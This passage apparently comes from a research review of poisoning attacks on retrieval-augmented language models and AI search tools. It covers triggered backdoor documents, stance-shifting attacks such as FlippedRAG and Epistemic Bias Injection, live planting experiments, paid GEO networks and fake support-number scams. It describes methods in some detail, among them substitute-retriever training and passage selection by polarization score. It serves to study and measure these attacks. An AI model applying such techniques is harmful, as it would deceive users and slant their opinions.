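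Some of this gap may come from coherence rather than authority. Swapping the answer in a genuine document can make the document incoherent, as Jeripity Venkata noted of older experiments. The authoritative versions had additional text written to support the false answer, which could make them more coherent as well as more official. The experiment shows that careful forgeries work better than careless ones, but it is weaker evidence about whether authority or coherence is responsible.

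Good structure also helped true documents in a companion test. When half of the documents supported a wrong answer, rewriting the correct ones as complete chains of evidence raised the average accuracy of the same three models from 80% to 88%. When three-quarters were false, accuracy rose from 73% to more than 83%. Models seem to rely more on documents that answer the whole question, and honest writers can use this as easily as attackers can.

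AuthChain succeeded less often when the target question came after a conversation on the same subject. After three rounds of discussion, its success rate against GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, and from 74% to 54% and 57% on the other two datasets. The researchers suggest that the earlier discussion sometimes supplied evidence for the correct answer. Most published success rates come from isolated questions, so they may overstate how often an attack works on a user who has already been discussing the topic.

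### Attacks with a trigger

Trigger-based attacks such as Phantom tie a planted text to a word or phrase instead of a particular question. Zhang and colleagues describe Phantom as steering the model towards biased or harmful answers whenever the trigger appears. Qazi and colleagues say it needs only one document and uses natural words as triggers. BadRAG lets the attacker choose triggers more freely and, according to *One Shot Dominance*, is meant to expose private information or stop the system from answering.

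Both attacks are white-box. The attacker has to make the document score highly for questions that may have only the trigger in common, and keep it out of the results for all others, which is hard to do without the retriever's parameters. A refusal or a leaked file is a change in the system's behaviour rather than a false claim about the world, so these attacks are closer to prompt injection than to a false news item. Xu and colleagues list a related attack, PR-Attack, which tunes a trigger in the prompt together with the planted texts.

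Thornton provides some evidence that selective retrieval is hard, using target questions instead of trigger words. The attack needed two planted documents: a mostly harmless one that linked ordinary subjects to the attacker's topic, and another that carried the harmful content. In a collection of 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, both documents reached the top five in 19 of 50 attempts. They also stayed out of the results for harmless questions in only three of the 50. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, they were retrieved every time for the target question, but also for nearly all of the harmless ones, because so few other articles used the vocabulary of computer security.

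An ordinary false web page about a company behaves a little like a triggered document, since the retriever will mostly return it when a question names the company. But the retriever also matches the page on its subject, so a question about the company's pension scheme is unlikely to bring up a false story about its products. A document that is retrieved for every question containing the name, regardless of subject, is hard to explain as an accident.

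### Questions that need several steps

In two published sets of tests, PoisonedRAG did best on multi-step questions, even though a system that has to gather several facts could notice that one of them doesn't fit. Zou and colleagues' highest black-box result with PaLM 2, 99%, was on HotpotQA, the multi-step dataset. *One Shot Dominance* says that earlier attacks such as PoisonedRAG work only on simple questions, but in its own single-document comparison, PoisonedRAG averaged about 60% on HotpotQA, compared with 56% on Natural Questions and 45% on MS-MARCO.

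An attacker can plant a false answer to a multi-step question without working through the steps. To find where a film's director was born, a model may need to get the director's name from one article and the birthplace from another, while a planted document can state a false birthplace directly. A system that retrieves once and answers once has no separate step in which the false answer would be compared with the true intermediate fact, in this case the director's name.

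Agents search repeatedly and decide what to look up next. When Zou and colleagues tried the black-box attack on an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, its success rate fell to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. An agent writes its own search queries, so a planted text that opens with the user's exact question probably loses some of its advantage. But the attack was designed for a different kind of system. An attacker who expected an agent could write separate documents for the searches it was likely to make, and researchers have since attacked automated fact-checkers in a similar way.

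### Fact-checking systems

A fact-checking system retrieves evidence about a claim and returns a verdict, such as "supported" or "refuted". Someone spreading false information has a reason to corrupt such a system, since it could then label their false claims "supported". Zou and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to fact-checking and tested it on 100 claims from FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. Their black-box attack produced the wrong verdict they wanted on 97% of the claims.

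That was a simple system that retrieved evidence once. More complex systems use several language-model agents to break a claim into smaller claims, check each one and combine the results into a verdict with a written justification. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacks these systems by splitting the claim in the same way and planting separate evidence against each part. It uses the system's published justifications to work out what the evidence needs to say. Its success rates were 8.9 to 21.2% higher than those of earlier attacks, depending on the number of planted texts. Removing the justifications would hinder the attacker, but it would also make the tool less useful, because they let readers judge the verdict.

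Qazi and colleagues studied false evidence that reads like ordinary reporting. For each claim, a language model wrote five sentences supporting the wrong verdict. One true claim was that Amazon had asked the public for donations to fund sick leave for contractors during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of the false sentences written against it, one cited official company statements, another a report from an employment organisation, and a third internal audits that had supposedly found no record of such a campaign. None of them contains a command or garbled text.

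The damage depended heavily on the task. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which combines how many verdicts of each kind the system finds with how many of those are right. The score fell by 1 to 15% on a dataset with three possible verdicts, and by 12 to 47% on one with six, including finer grades such as "barely true". In the worst case, planted sentences made up 35% of the retrieved evidence and the score dropped to 0.15 from 0.28, which was already low.

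Qazi and colleagues contaminated only the training evidence, so these figures don't measure what would happen if someone planted evidence in a working fact-checker's corpus. The verifier was a small classifier rather than a modern language model, and the attack results come from a single run of each set-up. Zou and colleagues' FEVER test and *Fact2Fiction* are older but give more direct evidence about planting at the time of use. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a 2026 survey, still lists single-document poisoning as a problem that defences for retrieved evidence haven't solved.

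### Newer models

The main success rates come from models that are now old. PoisonedRAG tested models from 2023, the newest model in CorruptRAG was GPT-4o, and the newest in AuthChain was DeepSeek-V3. Among these models, the newer ones don't look clearly safer. A crude forgery fooled GPT-4o less often than GPT-3.5, but AuthChain's attack misled GPT-4o on 81 to 88% of questions, about as often as it misled the other models tested.

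In a more recent experiment, Thornton found large differences between models. He tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, giving each model the two planted documents and five harmless ones. The attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93% with Llama 4. But there were only 15 scenarios per model, so these figures represent seven and 14 successes, and the 95% confidence interval for the GPT-5.3 rate is about 25 to 70%. The documents were also put directly into the context, so they didn't have to be retrieved.

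More importantly, the planted text in that experiment contained harmful instructions, such as how to get around a company's login system, and the attack counted as successful if the model passed them on. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, but not to refuse to name the chief executive of OpenAI, so GPT-5.3's lower rate may be weak evidence of how it would handle a false fact.

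Jeripity Venkata's results are more relevant to false facts and less encouraging. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always followed a lone false sentence, so the generation condition is still easy to meet when no other document disagrees. None of these experiments shows how often models this recent would side with one CorruptRAG or AuthChain document against four genuine ones.

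## How can accurate but one-sided documents shift an opinion?

A fact-checker can reject a false claim, such as one that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, by comparing it with other sources, but can't settle a question like "Should governments regulate carbon emissions more strictly?" that way. An article about jobs lost in coal towns may be correct in every sentence, and so may an article about deaths from air pollution. A system that retrieves three articles of one kind will probably give a slanted answer, even if every statement in them is true.

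It's also hard to say what an unslanted answer would be. Wu and Saxena avoid the problem by comparing the system's answers before and after planting and attributing any difference to the attacker. This is a sensible way to measure an attack, but it makes the existing corpus the standard, however slanted it was. If a corpus leaned heavily to one side, opponents of that side could plant documents that made the answers more balanced, and this would still count as an attack. Wu and Saxena accept that consequence because their objection is to an outsider secretly changing the mix of views.

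### Moving partisan documents up the ranking

The attacker in FlippedRAG promotes existing arguments instead of writing new ones. Chen and colleagues took the arguments from ProCon.org, a website that covers both sides of public controversies. They picked 30 topics at random, added the passages to a corpus of about 500,000 documents, and tried to push passages on one side of each topic into the top three results.

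To do this, the attacker first trains the substitute retriever on pairs of passages. Those that the real system repeated serve as positive examples, while passages from lower in the same list, or random ones from public sources, serve as negative examples. Training minimises

L = −(1/|D|) Σ log [ R(q, d₊) / ( R(q, d₊) + Σ R(q, d₋) ) ]

where D is the set of example pairs and R is the substitute's score for a passage on question q. The loss falls as the substitute learns to score the positive passage d₊ above the negative ones, d₋.

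The attacker then uses the substitute to find a short string, 15 tokens long in these experiments, and puts it at the start of a passage that already takes the desired side. The search selects for strings that raise the passage's score, read fluently and lead naturally into the text. The attacker leaves the rest of the passage unchanged.

Chen and colleagues altered three to ten passages per topic. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, labelled each answer as opposing, neutral or supporting, and an attack succeeded if the new answer was closer to the attacker's side than the old one. The table gives the percentage of topics on which the attack succeeded, first for attacks aimed at support and then for those aimed at opposition.

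| Retriever | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 53 / 53 | 47 / 47 | 37 / 47 |
| ANCE | 53 / 37 | 57 / 40 | 47 / 47 |
| Co-Condenser | 43 / 33 | 37 / 37 | 37 / 33 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 30 / 40 | 33 / 40 | 30 / 37 |
| Contriever, nothing altered | 7 | 10 | 7 |

The last row comes from asking an untouched system the same questions twice. Some answers changed because language models don't always give the same response, but far fewer changed than under attack. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the newest of the four retrievers, was among the hardest to manipulate, though the attack still worked on at least 30% of topics.

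These successes include changes from neutral to supportive, so "flipped" is too strong a word for some of them. With opposing scored as 0, neutral as 1 and supporting as 2, the average stance shift ranged from 0.23 to 0.70, less than one step. Chen and colleagues also seem to have included in the total topics where the answer already took the attacker's side and couldn't move any closer to it. The success rate among answers that could still move was therefore probably higher than the rate in the table.

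With Contriever, the attack raised the chosen side's share of the top three documents by 37 percentage points, or about one extra document. That small change was enough to shift Llama 3's answers on 16 of the 30 topics. In one case, the answer went from strongly opposing corporal punishment in schools to arguing for it. A retriever that happened to rank documents with one side's vocabulary higher could cause the same one-document change without an attacker.

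Training the substitute helped only modestly, given the work involved. The attack shifted 30 to 53% of Llama 3's answers after training, compared with 20 to 43% when the attacker tuned the strings on a public ranking model that had learned nothing from the hidden retriever.

Simpler attacks also did well. Chen and colleagues adapted PoisonedRAG to opinions by replacing the false claim with one-sided text. It succeeded on 57% of topics when the attacker wanted support and on 67% when the attacker wanted opposition. FlippedRAG scored 63% and 53% in the same comparison, although another table in the paper gives 53% instead of 63% for what appears to be the same test. Chen and colleagues' main argument for FlippedRAG is that its documents look more natural than PoisonedRAG's, which are easy to spot because they open with the user's exact question.

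One-sided text succeeded on 40% and 37% of topics without any help in getting retrieved. Of the tests, this is the closest to inherited bias. Anyone could therefore have achieved most of what the more elaborate attacks did by simply arguing for one side.

### Covering a whole topic

Someone considering a vegetarian diet may ask about protein, cost and the climate, and each question can retrieve different documents. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write 40 questions on each of more than 80 ProCon topics, then removed near-duplicates. Their attack, Topic-FlipRAG, is designed to make the system retrieve the same five documents for as many of these questions as possible.

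A language model lists the main subjects that come up across the questions and checks which ones a document neglects. It then adds the missing subjects by replacing words, rewriting sentences and inserting short phrases. It can change only about a fifth of the text and must keep the meaning close to the original. It must also keep supporting the attacker's position, because the edited documents drifted towards neutrality without this rule. Finally, the attacker adds a ten-token string, tuned on a public ranking model to score well across all the questions.

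Gong and colleagues made the test harder by starting with the five least relevant documents on the attacker's side. With Contriever as the retriever, the attack still raised that side's share of the top three results by 22 to 26 percentage points. The stance of the answers changed by 0.48 to 0.50 on the same scale from 0 to 2, compared with about 0.24 with unaltered documents. The difference of roughly 0.25 is equivalent to one answer in four moving by a full step. With two other retrievers, the difference was slightly smaller, between 0.18 and 0.23.

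Unlike FlippedRAG's measure, this one counts a change away from the attacker's side as much as a change towards it, because Gong and colleagues took the absolute difference between the two stance scores. An attack that only made the answers more erratic would also raise the figure, and subtracting the 0.24 wouldn't correct for that. However, the retrieved documents did move towards the attacker's side, and so did the answers in a case study on binge-watching. Before the attack, the system gave a balanced answer when asked whether the habit is addictive or relaxing. Afterwards, it stressed whichever side the attacker had chosen.

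The editing and the string worked much better together than separately. In a test with Llama 3.1, the stance change was 0.27 with no attack, 0.37 with the edits alone, 0.40 with the string alone and 0.64 with both. The stance change rose to 0.72 when the attacker started with the five most relevant documents instead of the five least relevant. A real attacker would have no reason to choose the least relevant ones, so the main results may understate the method's effect.

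### Writing new passages from one side

In Wu and Saxena's attack, Epistemic Bias Injection, a language model writes partisan passages and the attacker uses a calculation to select the most one-sided.

The calculation relies on an assumption about embeddings. If several passages discuss the same question and differ mainly in how they answer it, their embeddings should differ mainly along one direction. To find this direction, the attacker has a language model write eight passages with different views and converts them into embeddings. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the direction in which the embeddings are most spread out:

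u = argmax_{‖u‖=1} Var(E · u)

Each row of E is the embedding of one passage, and u is a direction with a length of 1. The polarization score of any passage d is its position along this direction:

PS(d) = u · E(d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three passages about banning cars from city centres have the embeddings (0.9, 0.4), (0.9, 0.0) and (0.9, −0.4). The first number is the same for all three and might reflect the topic. Only the second varies, so u is (0, 1) and the scores are 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Somebody has to read a passage to find out whether positive scores mean support for the ban or opposition to it.

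Two passages with similar embeddings always have similar scores, because their scores can't differ by more than the distance between the embeddings. But two passages with the same score may have little in common apart from their stance.

To test whether the polarization score tracks stance, Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on 50 controversial questions, using a seven-point scale from opposed to supportive. The ratings agreed closely with the scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean that both put the passages in exactly the same order.

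The attacker picks the passage at one end of the scale, has the language model write ten more with the same stance, and discards any whose scores differ too much. The new passages can use different evidence and styles, so they don't look like copies of one another. The attacker then publishes them and waits for the system to index them.

Once the retriever returned these passages, the answers moved in the same direction. The shift grew with the number of planted passages and was similar for Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1. Across the 452 questions in the main dataset, a larger shift in the retrieved passages generally meant a larger shift in the answer. Wu and Saxena measure both shifts with a polarization score, so it's hard to tell whether a typical answer went from neutral to supportive or only became slightly more favourable. The results also can't be compared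 directly with the stance shifts in the other two studies.

Two features of the set-up probably enlarged the shift. The planted passages displaced between 15% and 98% of the relevant genuine pages that the retriever would otherwise have placed in the top five, depending on how many passages the attacker added. At the upper end, almost all the text the model received was planted. The prompt also included instructions to think critically about the passages and reach a conclusion instead of summarising them. Wu and Saxena present this as a precaution, but it also encourages the model to take a side. A chatbot instructed to set out both sides of a controversy might have shifted less.

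### Are the planted passages accurate?

Wu and Saxena describe the planted passages as factually correct. They checked this with WikiCheck, which automatically compares sentences with Wikipedia. It couldn't judge about 70% of the sentences in either the planted or the ordinary passages. Of the sentences it could judge, it found support for 73% in passages planted for one side, 79% in those planted for the other, and 63% in ordinary passages. A filter that removed the passages with the fewest supported claims would therefore remove more ordinary text than planted text.

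This is good evidence that sentence-by-sentence fact-checking won't stop the attack, but weaker evidence that the passages are true. The tool confirmed only about a quarter of all the planted sentences. Of the planted sentences it could judge, it marked 21 to 27% as false, compared with 37% in ordinary passages. Since the main corpus consists of Wikipedia pages, the tool must often be wrong. Wu and Saxena point out that a sentence can look false when separated from its context. They also say they designed their instructions to the language model to keep the passages accurate, but in the published wording they ask for persuasive articles with a given stance and don't mention accuracy.

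True statements can mislead when they leave out the facts needed to judge them. In one of Wu and Saxena's examples, a user asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for adolescents. The original answer cites extensive clinical trials and monitoring across millions of doses. The manipulated answer calls the vaccine generally safe but adds that some experts are concerned about reports of persistent fatigue and possible long-term effects. Such reports can exist even if the vaccine causes no fatigue, because some adolescents become tired for other reasons after any vaccination. To judge the reports, a reader would need to know whether vaccinated adolescents have more fatigue than unvaccinated ones, and a one-sided passage can leave that out.

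Wu and Saxena expect the attack to be harder where factual consensus is strong, because fewer accurate passages depart from it. Their results are consistent with this. On open-ended questions with a Wikipedia corpus, 86 to 88% of the planted passages were both more relevant than the genuine ones and clearly one-sided, compared with 44 to 50% on Reddit discussions, where the questions were narrower.

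### Amplifying a stereotype

An attacker can also strengthen a bias the model already has. In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) planted text to make models choose stereotyped answers more often. They used two standard sets of multiple-choice questions. In BBQ, the model picks one of two people or answers that it can't tell. In StereoSet, it completes a sentence with a stereotype, the opposite of the stereotype or something unrelated.

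The attack, called BRRA, raised the share of stereotyped completions about older people from 5–20% to 50–90% across four models. The largest increase was in Llama 3 8B, from 20 to 90%. For Asian people, the share rose from 25–35% to 50–55%. On the BBQ questions about gender and disability, it rose in every test, by 10 to 67 percentage points.

BRRA's texts are one-sided but not accurate. The attacker improves them with a reward that combines how credible a text looks, how authoritative it seems and how often it produces the stereotyped answer. Texts earn part of the authority reward by citing fictitious studies, which a fact-checker might catch.

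The attacker in BRRA also has far more power than the others. Besides adding documents, they shift the documents' stored embeddings towards the question, place the documents first in the index and write the prompt that presents them to the model. Whenever the model gives a biased answer, they turn it into another document and add it. Someone who could do all this would control much of the system, so BRRA is a poor guide to what an outsider could achieve.

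Not all of these powers were necessary, though. BM25, the keyword formula, also retrieved the planted documents every time. It doesn't use embeddings, so shifting them can't have helped, and the text alone must have been enough. In a comparison using GPT-4o-mini and questions about gender, ordinary corpus poisoning raised the share of stereotyped answers from 33% to between 50 and 57%, while BRRA raised it to 80%. The scores in these tests differ by multiples of about 5 or 7 percentage points, which suggests that each is based on only 15 to 20 questions. The large increases are still convincing, but a difference of 10 points may be due to one or two questions.

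All four models gave some stereotyped answers before anyone planted documents. If a user complained about such an answer, the developer could attribute it to the model's training and might never look for an attacker.

### Effects on people

Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues each tested whether slanted answers change users' opinions. Each study had 54 participants in two groups of 27. One group used a question-answering service with a clean corpus, and the other used the same service after documents had been planted in the corpus. Neither group knew the purpose of the study. Afterwards, participants gave their own opinions on a seven-point scale. Gong and colleagues' participants were university students, who used the service for three rounds on each topic. The table gives the difference between the groups as a percentage of the full scale.

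| Study | Topic | Attacker's aim | Clean | Planted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlippedRAG | Genetically modified organisms | Support | 4.88 of 7 | 5.55 of 7 | 11% |
| FlippedRAG | Corporate income tax | Opposition | 3.59 of 7 | 2.70 of 7 | 15% |
| FlippedRAG | Medical aid in dying | Opposition | 4.70 of 7 | 2.66 of 7 | 34% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | Becoming vegetarian | Support | 0.45 of 1 | 0.61 of 1 | 16% |
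| Topic-FlipRAG | Colonising space | Opposition | 0.76 of 1 | 0.59 of 1 | 17% |

All five differences were in the direction the attacker intended, and Chen and colleagues found that their three were statistically significant. The smallest difference, for genetically modified organisms, could still reflect a true effect close to zero, because the means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04 to 1.3 points. The interval for medical aid in dying is well above zero, at about 1.1 to 3.0 points.

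The designs leave some doubt about the size of the effect. The researchers compared two groups after they had used the service, rather than comparing each person's opinion before and after, so some of the difference may come from who was in each group. The participants also gave their opinions shortly after reading the answers, and opinions formed in a few minutes with a chatbot may fade, particularly on a subject many people have thought little about, such as corporate tax. However, real users may return to the same service many times.

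A later paper, *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), spread planted documents across a wider network of related questions, so that the attack did not depend on any single question. In its user study, 51% of participants moved towards the attacker's side, and the average change in opinion was 24%. The study also tested whether participants noticed the manipulation, and more than 85% either thought there was none or were wrong about which subject the attacker had targeted.

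This effect may not depend on the language model. In an earlier experiment, Chen, Liu and Liu had participants rate a topic after seeing either normal or manipulated search results, and the manipulation influenced their views. But someone reading search results can see that three articles come from the same campaign, whereas a generated answer may merge them into what looks like a neutral summary.

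### How well do these studies measure stance?

Language models did most of the grading. Chen and colleagues and Gong and colleagues both used Qwen2.5-72B to classify answers, and both cite its large size as the reason. Wu and Saxena write that Gong and colleagues validated this kind of grading against human annotators, but the preprint of Topic-FlipRAG describes no such check. Wu and Saxena then rely on that validation when they compare their own score with ratings from GPT-5.2, a different model from the one Gong and colleagues used. A modern language model can probably tell a supportive answer from an opposing one. Telling a neutral answer from a mildly supportive one is harder, and many of the successes in FlippedRAG may depend on that distinction.

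A further problem with Wu and Saxena's measure is that the attacker selects passages using the same polarization score that the researchers use to measure the answers. If the score responds to something besides stance, such as vocabulary typical of one side, the attacker will select passages with more of that vocabulary. A model that repeats the vocabulary will then seem to have shifted, even if it mentions the arguments only to reject them. Having people read a sample of answers from before and after the attack would settle much of this doubt.

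The choice of topics also limits the results. With only 30 topics, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a ten-point gap between two retrievers is a difference of three topics. Chen and colleagues report a stronger effect on questions about government than on questions about health, but their percentages imply groups of only 6 to 13 topics. ProCon also sorts its material into arguments for and against, which gives the attacker a ready supply of partisan passages and the grader a clear question. Many real questions, such as how a city should reduce traffic, have several possible answers and no obvious pair of sides.

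This is also the main objection to measuring a debate along one axis. Wu and Saxena argue that most disagreements are basically for or against, and that framing and evidence affect how people argue but not which side they take. That is often reasonable, and the correlation of 0.91 shows that the axis usually follows support and opposition. But GPT-5.2 also had to rate every passage on a single scale from opposed to supportive, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a second dimension.

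The kind of argument a passage makes, as well as the side it supports, could matter to an attacker. Two passages may both support nuclear power, one because it emits little carbon and the other because it makes a country less dependent on imported gas. A company that sells reactors might not care which argument users see, but a government trying to draw attention away from climate change would. It could fill the retrieved results with passages about gas imports and leave the balance between support and opposition unchanged. Wu and Saxena think that changing the framing alone is unlikely to alter beliefs systematically. Political campaigners seem to disagree, since they work hard to influence which aspect of an issue people talk about. This kind of attack might barely change the polarization score, so BiasDef, the filter that Wu and Saxena built on that score, could miss it.

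## Has this happened to AI search tools in use?

Publicly available AI search tools have cited planted pages and repeated their claims. Researchers have shown this by planting harmless pages themselves, and at least one commercial network plants pages in very large numbers. Finding out how often planted pages change the answers people rely on is much harder, because outsiders can see which pages a tool cites but rarely who wrote them or why.

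### Tests on live tools

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough live test, reported in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In April 2026 they wrote articles on three topics: an invented concept, a debate about technology and an invented product. They posted articles on each topic to nine publishing sites, including Medium, YouTube and Baidu's Baijiahao, and questioned ten AI search tools daily for a week. Each article contained markers, such as made-up names and figures. The researchers had first checked that these markers did not appear on the web or in the tools' earlier answers, so a marker in a later answer almost certainly came from their posts.

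Eight of the ten tools cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. The table covers each tool's answers from the day it first cited one.

| Tool | Answers | Cited a planted article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 25 | 64% | 48% |
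| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

DeepSeek and Qwen never cited it. The rates look high partly because they leave out the days before a tool found the articles. Over the whole week and all three topics, the tools cited a planted article in 17.5% of answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%. Perplexity cited the articles in more than a third of its answers about the concept without once repeating a marker, so a citation alone is weak evidence that a page shaped the answer. (An answer could also use an article's argument and leave out the markers, which would make the last column too low.)

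Only three tools cited the articles on the technology debate, and only three cited those on the invented product. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing web pages diluted the effect. That is easy to believe for the debate, and it may also apply to the product, since a question about what to buy can bring up pages about real products. In a follow-up with ten more invented topics and three posts on each, nine topics produced at least one citation or marker, and 32% of all answers cited a post. Planting posts on invented topics therefore usually works, but those posts have no honest pages to compete with. The experiments provide much less evidence about questions that many good pages already answer.

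The choice of site mattered a great deal. For five little-known places, the researchers put one article on a site that AI tools often cite and a matching article on a site they rarely or never cite. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers sooner. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 posts to have any visible effect, and even 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog had no visible effect within a week. This supports the suspicion that laboratory attacks overstate what someone with a new website can do. But an attacker can avoid this problem by posting on sites the tools already cite. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 sites linked to frequently cited domains, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both.

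Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. The researchers deleted all the articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the concept when they stopped measuring on the fifteenth. A moderator who removes a post from a website can't remove it from a search tool's stored copy of the web.

Informal tests have had similar results. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* describes how the search consultant Lily Ray published an article about a made-up Google update, which she said Google had approved over leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented both claims as fact, although Ray's site was the only source. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, invented a maker of luxury paperweights and spread conflicting stories about it. According to PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually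 proved about AI search*, almost all of the eight AI tools tested used the false stories, even though the maker's official website denied them. Ahrefs's conclusion that the tools choose lies over truth goes too far, because the invented company's site lacked the years of links and press coverage that usually distinguish a real company's site from other pages.

### Short comments on pages the tools already use

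An attacker can also add text to an existing page. This can work against deep-research agents, which run many searches for one question and write a report from the results. Nobody can predict those searches, but Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that they kept returning the same few pages. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Between 17 and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, where users write the content. For each agent, at least ten of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for more than one question.

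The researchers simulated the attack and posted nothing online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting something invented to the result for the most frequently retrieved page. In one example, the added text recommended a Mexican restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist. The invented item appeared in the final reports in 31% of runs with the agent Co-STORM, 37% with STORM and 22% with OmniThink. The paper's headline range of 38 to 51% counts only the runs in which the search returned the altered page.

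This set-up favoured the attacker. Search engines show only about 25 words from each page, and the added sentence always appeared next to them, whereas a real comment deep in a thread often wouldn't. In a less favourable version, the researchers gave the agents whole Reddit threads and added a passage of about 130 words to the end of up to three of them. The agents still mentioned the invention in 18 to 31% of reports. The rate also depended on the subject. When the altered page was retrieved, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45 to 100% of reports, compared with 0 to 30% for an invented cryptocurrency investment.

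All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is now an old model. For commercial agents, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov could check only which pages the finished reports cited. User-written pages made up 12% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% (three of 748) from OpenAI's equivalent.

After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements said people were already trying this on their forums. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides because sellers had flooded it with inauthentic posts, and that a company called RedRover advertises brand placements on Reddit as a way to change AI search results. The Cornell researchers then ran 460 supplement questions through their simulation, and Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. The 10%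 figure estimates what such posts could do, since the simulation did not measure the effect of the real ones.

### Generative engine optimisation

RedRover's service is a form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing pages so that AI tools cite them. Some GEO is ordinary marketing, such as a company answering common questions clearly on its own website. Other GEO providers publish articles for clients under accounts that look independent.

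Liu and colleagues paid one provider 14 dollars to promote a research technique they had invented. The provider published 13 posts on five Chinese sites within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated the markers. The researchers documented every step from the payment to the answer, which makes this unusually clear evidence of paid planting, though a single purchase can't show how often it succeeds.

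Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced a much larger operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO agency and identified the accounts that published them. They then looked for other accounts promoting the same clients and kept those that seemed coordinated, for example because several posted about the same obscure brand within a day. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three platforms, with about 466,000 articles that appeared to be paid promotion. On the video site Bilibili, the median account had nine followers. Few people can have been reading these accounts directly, so the articles depended on being found by search engines and AI tools.

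It is less clear how much of this material was aimed at AI tools. Some of the articles date from 2019, well before AI search. However, ranked lists of recommended products rose from 16% of promotions on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Such lists suit ordinary search engines too, but they are especially useful to a tool that has to give one answer to "which brand is best?"

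The researchers asked nine AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for recommendations in nine product categories. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that could be retrieved. The share rises to 7.2% if apparent copies on other sites are included, and to 20% if every page that named the client in question is counted, which is an upper limit because it includes genuine news coverage. Wenxin draws heavily on Baidu's own publishing platform, and 18% of its cited pages came directly from the network's accounts, compared with none of ChatGPT's.

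In a second set of questions, the tools named the network's client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category in 68%. Some clients are real brands with their own reputations, so the tools might have named them even without the network's pages. Clients with more promotional articles weren't named more often. The study therefore shows that AI tools use the network's pages, but not that the pages caused the recommendations.

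The case of one bicycle brand is more convincing. Since June 2024, 188 accounts had published 1,185 articles naming it, and many of the articles ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens", with the client brand as king. When the researchers asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it gave this ranking in two of three answers. Of the answers' 98 references, 51 had the brand or the ranking in their titles. The phrase is distinctive enough to help trace the answers to the articles, much like a marker planted by a researcher, but nobody checked Wenxin's answers before the campaign began.

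Health products, where bad advice can do more harm than it does with bicycles, accounted for 17% of the network's promotions for lesser-known brands. One page that an AI tool cited ranked a brand of the supplement quercetin first and claimed that its "lung-clearing effect" was 87% ahead. In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. Regulators later described malicious GEO as a form of data poisoning. After the broadcast, the network's ranked lists became less common, but other formats, such as articles framed as buyers' questions, became more common. The number of accounts publishing each month didn't fall.

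### Fake phone numbers and phishing pages

Criminals have the simpler aim of getting one false phone number or web address into an answer. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) describes a campaign in which scammers post fake customer-service numbers for well-known companies. Someone who asks an AI tool how to cancel a flight may get the number of a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help but charges far more than the airline would. The scammers post the numbers on social media and on government and university websites, adding emojis and unusual characters to get past filters.

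The three Israeli researchers who uncovered the campaign found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. They counted the brands targeted, not those for which an AI tool gave out a fake support number, so the figure is little help in estimating how often the attack works. The intent to deceive is obvious, and the scammers' reported use of GEO techniques suggests that AI tools were a target. But scammers were planting fake support numbers in ordinary search results long before chatbots existed, and one post can target both search engines and AI tools.

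Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its vulnerability reporting programme. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. Tang and colleagues did find such variation. When they asked the same tool the same question three times, all three answers agreed on whether to name the client only 71% of the time. But variation is a poor reason to dismiss the report, because a fake number that appears in one answer out of ten will still reach many people.

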